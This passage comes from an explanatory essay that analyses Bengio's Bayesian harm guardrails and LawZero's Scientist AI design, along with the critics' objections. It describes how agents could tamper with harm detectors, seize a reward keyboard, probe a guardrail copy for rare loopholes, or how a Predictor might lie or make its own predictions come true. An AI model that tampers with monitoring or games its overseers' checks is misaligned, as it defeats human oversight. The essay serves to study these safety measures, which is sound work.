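The proofs also don't cover a continuum of theories. Each theory would have a weight of zero, so the set rule couldn't rank them by weight.

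Statisticians have partial substitutes. For smooth families of theories with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior concentrates around the true parameter values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior for its bias would have a standard deviation of about 0.005. A guardrail could use this result if theories with nearly the same parameter values always gave nearly the same risk, but they may not. For example, a small error in the estimated strength of a beam can change the prediction of whether a bridge will stand.

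This objection looks the least serious. Any real machine can represent only finitely many theories, and if the truth lies between them, the problem is again that the true theory is missing.

### Harm as it occurs and harm as recorded

The last difficulty would remain even if the right theory were on the list and the posterior were perfect. A guardrail learns about harm from records, such as sensor readings, incident reports or human labels. For example, in a chemical plant with a leak detector, the true theory says that H = 1 when gas escapes, while a rival theory says that H = 1 when the detector registers a leak. The two theories agree about everything else.

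As long as the detector works, gas escapes exactly when the detector registers a leak, so both theories give the same probability to every observation, and no amount of data can separate them. If the detector fails, the data favor the rival theory, because the data come from the log and the rival predicts what the log will show. Suppose gas escapes and the log shows nothing. If the true theory gave an empty log a probability of 1% and the rival gave it 99%, the true theory's weight falls by a factor of 99 relative to the rival's.

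The two theories also differ on the effect of disconnecting the detector, which is the action that matters most. Under the rival theory, disconnecting it makes harm impossible, so an agent that wants to get a dangerous action past the guardrail would have a reason to tamper with the detector first.

Bengio and colleagues answer that, as α approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the consulted set contains both theories for as long as the recording process hasn't failed. If the true theory counts tampering as a harm in its own right, the guardrail's estimate is the high probability of harm under that theory, and the guardrail can block the first attempt. The records then remain sound and both theories remain in the set, so the guardrail can block the next attempt in the same way.

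Cohen and Hutter had made a similar argument about rewards. Suppose an operator types in an agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number someone enters, or that it is the operator's actual satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right, but a pessimistic agent would leave it alone, because seizing it would earn very little if the reward is the operator's satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter stress that this reassurance is informal, and that the worry deserves to be taken more seriously than their reply.

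For the guardrail, the answer depends on a very low α, which makes the guardrail overcautious, and on a true theory that counts tampering as harm. It also covers only the period before the first failure, which needn't involve an agent. For example, if a detector wears out and nobody logs a later leak, that could be enough to remove the true theory from the set.

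## Building the oracle: Scientist AI and its critics

The theorems assume that a Bayesian oracle is available. When Matt MacDermott presented the 2024 paper to fellow alignment researchers, he expected most of them to object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. It might even require *eliciting latent knowledge*, getting an AI to report what it internally represents as true rather than what a human would say or believe. MacDermott conceded the point and thought Bengio probably would too.

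### Training a network to stand in for the oracle

An exact oracle would have to sum over infinitely many theories to answer each question. Bengio instead proposes *amortized inference*, in which developers train a neural network to output approximate posterior probabilities. Most of the computing happens once, during training, and each later answer is quick. Older methods that move randomly among theories, spending more time on the more probable ones, could also approximate these probabilities in principle. Bengio expects a network to be far more efficient because it can exploit regularities and generalise to theories that never came up in training.

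He also argues that improving the approximation takes more computing power but not more data. The prior and the data determine the posterior even if nobody can calculate it, much as the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win. A larger network that trains for longer can therefore get closer to the posterior without new data. If he is right, more computing power would make this kind of AI safer, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios it makes things worse. But the network would converge on the posterior, which may differ from the truth, and more computing would not show which of two theories is right if the data leave them tied.

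The network also has to find the cautious theory. Bengio suggests training it to sample theories assuming that the action has caused harm, much as a worst-case scenario comes to a person's mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sampling a theory is then proportional to its posterior weight times the probability of harm under that theory, which is the product that the i.i.d. rule maximises. In the earlier example, theory C has only 5% of the posterior weight, but its product of 0.045 is 79% of the total, so the network would sample it about four times in five.

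### Which mistakes are dangerous

A trained network will make mistakes, and the February 2024 post sorts them by how much they matter. If the network has the right theories but slightly wrong weights, developers can measure the error and widen the safety margin to match. The network may also give weight to theories that the data contradict. This mostly makes the guardrail too cautious, because the network still gives weight to the true theory. Developers can also catch this error easily by sampling a theory, checking it against some of the data and correcting the network if the theory fails.

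Missing theories are much worse. If the network gives almost no weight to a theory that the data support, its predictions about harm may be confident but wrong, and sampling theories from the network won't reveal the mistake. Suppose a theory deserves a weight of 10% and the network gives it one in a billion. It would take about a billion draws, on average, to see that theory once, and every theory drawn before then could pass every check.

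Bengio proposes also drawing theories from a second, more exploratory model and adding every theory in the scientific literature to the candidates. The network would then miss only theories that humans also miss. That is reassuring for familiar hazards, but less so for a very capable AI, whose most dangerous options may be ones no human has a theory about.

An agent could also search for the guardrail's rare errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly clears one dangerous action in every million. That is good protection against an agent that proposes dangerous actions only by accident, but an agent that can try ten million of them against a copy of the guardrail will find about ten that pass. In his August 2024 post, Bengio says it is an open problem how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. In the February design, the same network would both propose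 actions and check them, so the proposer would lack any theory the checker lacked, but a guardrail around somebody else's agent doesn't have this protection.

### The 2024 debate

Several readers who debated the February post on AI safety forums doubted that the Bayesian approach would add much. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, which takes less computation. Developers train a handful of networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. One critic argued that training a network this way is roughly the same as drawing one theory from the posterior, so an ensemble is already an approximate Bayesian method. Another commenter recalled that a 2021 attempt at DeepMind to put a small Bayesian model on top of a large language model had done no better than an ensemble.

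The arithmetic only partly supports the critics. An ensemble of four would miss a theory with 5% of the weight about 81% of the time, while an ensemble of a hundred would miss it less than 1% of the time. Four draws from a sampler conditioned on harm, as Bengio proposes, would include theory C more than 99% of the time. A targeted search could therefore beat a small ensemble, provided the network has learned to do it accurately.

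No ensemble of practical size is useful for theories with tiny weights. The critics thought that a guardrail would have to ignore such theories anyway. One such theory is that harm occurs whenever a human wouldn't understand what is going on. A guardrail that applied it would block much of what makes a very capable AI worth having. A defender replied that a real posterior would at least let the user choose how much weight a theory needs before it counts, and vary that threshold with the situation.

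The critics' deeper objection was about how to tell whether a theory predicts harm. One of them argued that this is already a case of eliciting latent knowledge, and an especially general one, because it has to cover harms that take a long time to appear. Better inference doesn't help with that. A Bayesian network could be suitably cautious throughout training and fail catastrophically later, and its overseers couldn't tell whether it was lying or rightly confident for reasons no human understands.

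Defenders thought that caution could avoid this problem. The AI would learn many models of harm instead of one, and reject an action if any plausible model classified it as harmful. It wouldn't matter if one model had learned "a human would call this bad" instead of "this is bad", as long as the right model was also in the set. The critics answered that if the set were broad enough to guarantee that it included the right model, the AI would reject every action, and that narrowing the set sensibly is about as hard as learning the right model.

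The critics had the stronger argument. Like a very low α, the defence lets in false alarms along with the truth. It also assumes that training would produce the right model of harm, which the 2024 theorems don't address.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's later work takes on the problem of a network that might lie. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn against AI agents that can plan and pursue goals across almost every task humans perform. Their alternative is *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal that June to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

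The guardrail is still central to the plan. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation's research director, Iulian Serban, describes Scientist AI analysing the actions and history of other AI systems and blocking whatever may cause harm. LawZero also hopes Scientist AI will generate hypotheses for researchers in fields such as medicine.

Scientist AI's central component is the *Predictor*, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might give 5%. Language models also produce probabilities, but for which words come next. Bengio worries that a model trained to continue human text may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation.

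### Separating claims from facts

In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues propose first rewriting the training data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are still stated as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what and when. For instance, the data would record only that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true as part of explaining why the society made the claim.

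This gives users two ways to ask a question. In the "someone said" form, the answer is a prediction of what people would say. In the factual form, it should be the Predictor's own estimate of what is true. That would be a large step towards eliciting latent knowledge, but only if the factual form keeps its meaning on subjects where nearly all the data are hearsay. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one fact can explain many reports. (If a drug works, that explains both the doctors' advice and the patients' stories.) They treat this as an assumption to test. They also list requirements for the rewriting but don't give an algorithm for it.

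Instruments get more trust than people under this scheme. A leak detector's reading would count as a direct measurement, so a broken detector's false readings could enter the data as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest data-quality checks for them.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes sets of statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets. People can then read the reasoning. An argument that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should be hard to sustain, because training penalises inconsistent probabilities.

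Bengio (2025) argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The safety case is more qualified, because beliefs that the network can't put into words could stay hidden, and in principle part of the network could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

### No reward for consequences

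An accurate predictor can still be dangerous if it can make its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a player on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

To remove the incentive, Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariance*, meaning that nothing in training may reward or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset. The Predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects can't feed back into the same training run. The requirement rules out rewarding a model for users' approval and choosing between saved versions of a network by how well they did after release. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would therefore break the rule, even if it never changed the training code.

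Formally, training must treat equally probable futures alike. The safety case illustrates this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction influenced by the Predictor's forecast. If up and down are mirror images, a Predictor that treats them alike can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point. At 3 it would have to push up, so at −3 it would have to push down, away from the target. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

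The protection therefore depends on whether a harmful outcome has equally probable alternatives, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse for real harms. Their rule also applies to the training process, but a finished Predictor can still have lopsided errors.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even without an incentive, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem of the safety case limits the probability of this at every step of training:

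probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. (The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.)

Both factors depend on sorting all possible Predictors into bands by *loss*, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the exact posterior. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within any band. If dangerous Predictors make up at most one in a million of each band before training, and training multiplies their share by at most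 1,000, the chance of ending up with one is at most 0.1%. The proof takes a few lines, because a limit that holds in every band also holds on average across them.

The bands are necessary because training could find dangerous Predictors even if they are rare among random networks. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because it moves towards low loss. Comparing Predictors with similar loss removes this effect. The remaining question is whether training happens to favour dangerous Predictors over others that are about equally accurate.

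Bengio and colleagues expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be tiny because the harms they consider require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns with each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20000</sup>. They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

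But without independence, the share could be far larger. Neural networks generalise, so a network that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make the same mistake with every user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had this flaw, and it alone was enough to cause all 10,000 misjudgements, R<sub>shell</sub> would be at least 1% and the theorem could never give a bound below 1%.

The argument for a small C<sub>bad</sub> is that no training signal points towards danger, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. But such coincidences are possible. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary freely without much change in its loss. Nobody can compute either factor directly. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R<sub>shell</sub> by finding many dangerous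 Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

Readers who reject the assumption about C<sub>bad</sub> can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses that posterior. This result still assumes that such a guardrail is safe over a whole deployment, although small risks add up.

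According to the theorem, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that lies in the coordinated way that serious harm would require. This addresses the forum critics' worry about lying only indirectly, because it provides no way to tell an honest answer from a dishonest one.

### The cautious theory disappears

Before the system releases an answer, the 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the log-odds of harm if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, rather than searching for a cautious theory. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a threshold amount or more, the system withholds it. This threshold is labeled α in the safety case but is unrelated to the inclusion level. In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing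 this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

Each of these estimates approximates an average over all theories, weighted by posterior probability. The guardrail is therefore a version of the averaging rule, which allowed the dangerous action in the example of the ten advisers. The average is easier to approximate than the consulted set and should cause fewer false alarms. A minority theory can still raise it enough for a veto, and the operator can choose a strict threshold. But the estimate can still be lower than the true risk, so the guardrail lacks the property that made the 2024 bounds work.

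| | 2024 bounds | 2026 safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What the result limits | Probability of harm from each action | Probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor |
| Standard for judging harm | The true theory | The posterior, right or wrong |
| Guardrail's risk estimate | From a cautious theory | Approximate average over theories |
| Main premises | An exact oracle, with the true theory on its list | Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training keeps them rare |
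| Latent knowledge | An honest oracle, by assumption | A partial solution |

The most important change is in the standard for estimates, from the true probability of harm to the posterior probability. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of doing harm, but the data contain nothing like it and the posterior probability of harm is 1%. If its premises hold, the 2024 set rule gives an estimate of at least 30%, except with probability δ. A 2026 Predictor that answers 1% matches the posterior, so its underestimate of the true risk does not count as a danger under the theorem.

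Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also still require realizability, meaning that the prior must cover at least one correct model. The theorem on dangerous Predictors doesn't use that requirement, but without it there is less reason to trust the posterior used in the theorem to assess harm.

In exchange, the safety case addresses the danger that the network standing in for the oracle might have goals of its own, which the 2024 paper assumed away. The two approaches look compatible. A guardrail could query the Predictor for a cautious theory instead of an average, though Bengio and colleagues don't prove a bound for that combination.

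### Whether it can work in time

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method for building it falls short in both theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly avoids this difficulty because the Predictor treats its own released answers as events that affect the world.

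It is harder to dismiss the worry that, if the Predictor succeeds, a company could build an agent around it, since the safety case covers only the Predictor. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, describes the demand for agents as having been, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Bengio now believes that the same Predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. But the safety case, published two months after the interview, leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

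Wiblin also reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice, and fear that it will come too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing quickly and is expensive to match. Bengio answers that the new design need not cost more and that developers can build it step by step. He told 80,000 Hours that it could learn from the same kind of data as today's advanced models, in modified form.

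But LawZero can't adapt an existing language model and keep the guarantees, because the safety case requires a Predictor trained only on the rewritten data. Fine-tuning one could still provide evidence about whether the approach helps.

So far there is little evidence either way. The safety case proposes experiments but contains none. One proposal is to give the Predictor the same claim as a fact and as something "someone said", or in translation, and check that its answers are consistent. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page showed no test results for Scientist AI, although the page is incomplete and omits even the safety case. It does include an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The models easily detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activations, an ability that might one day help a model recognise that it is in training.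 In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.
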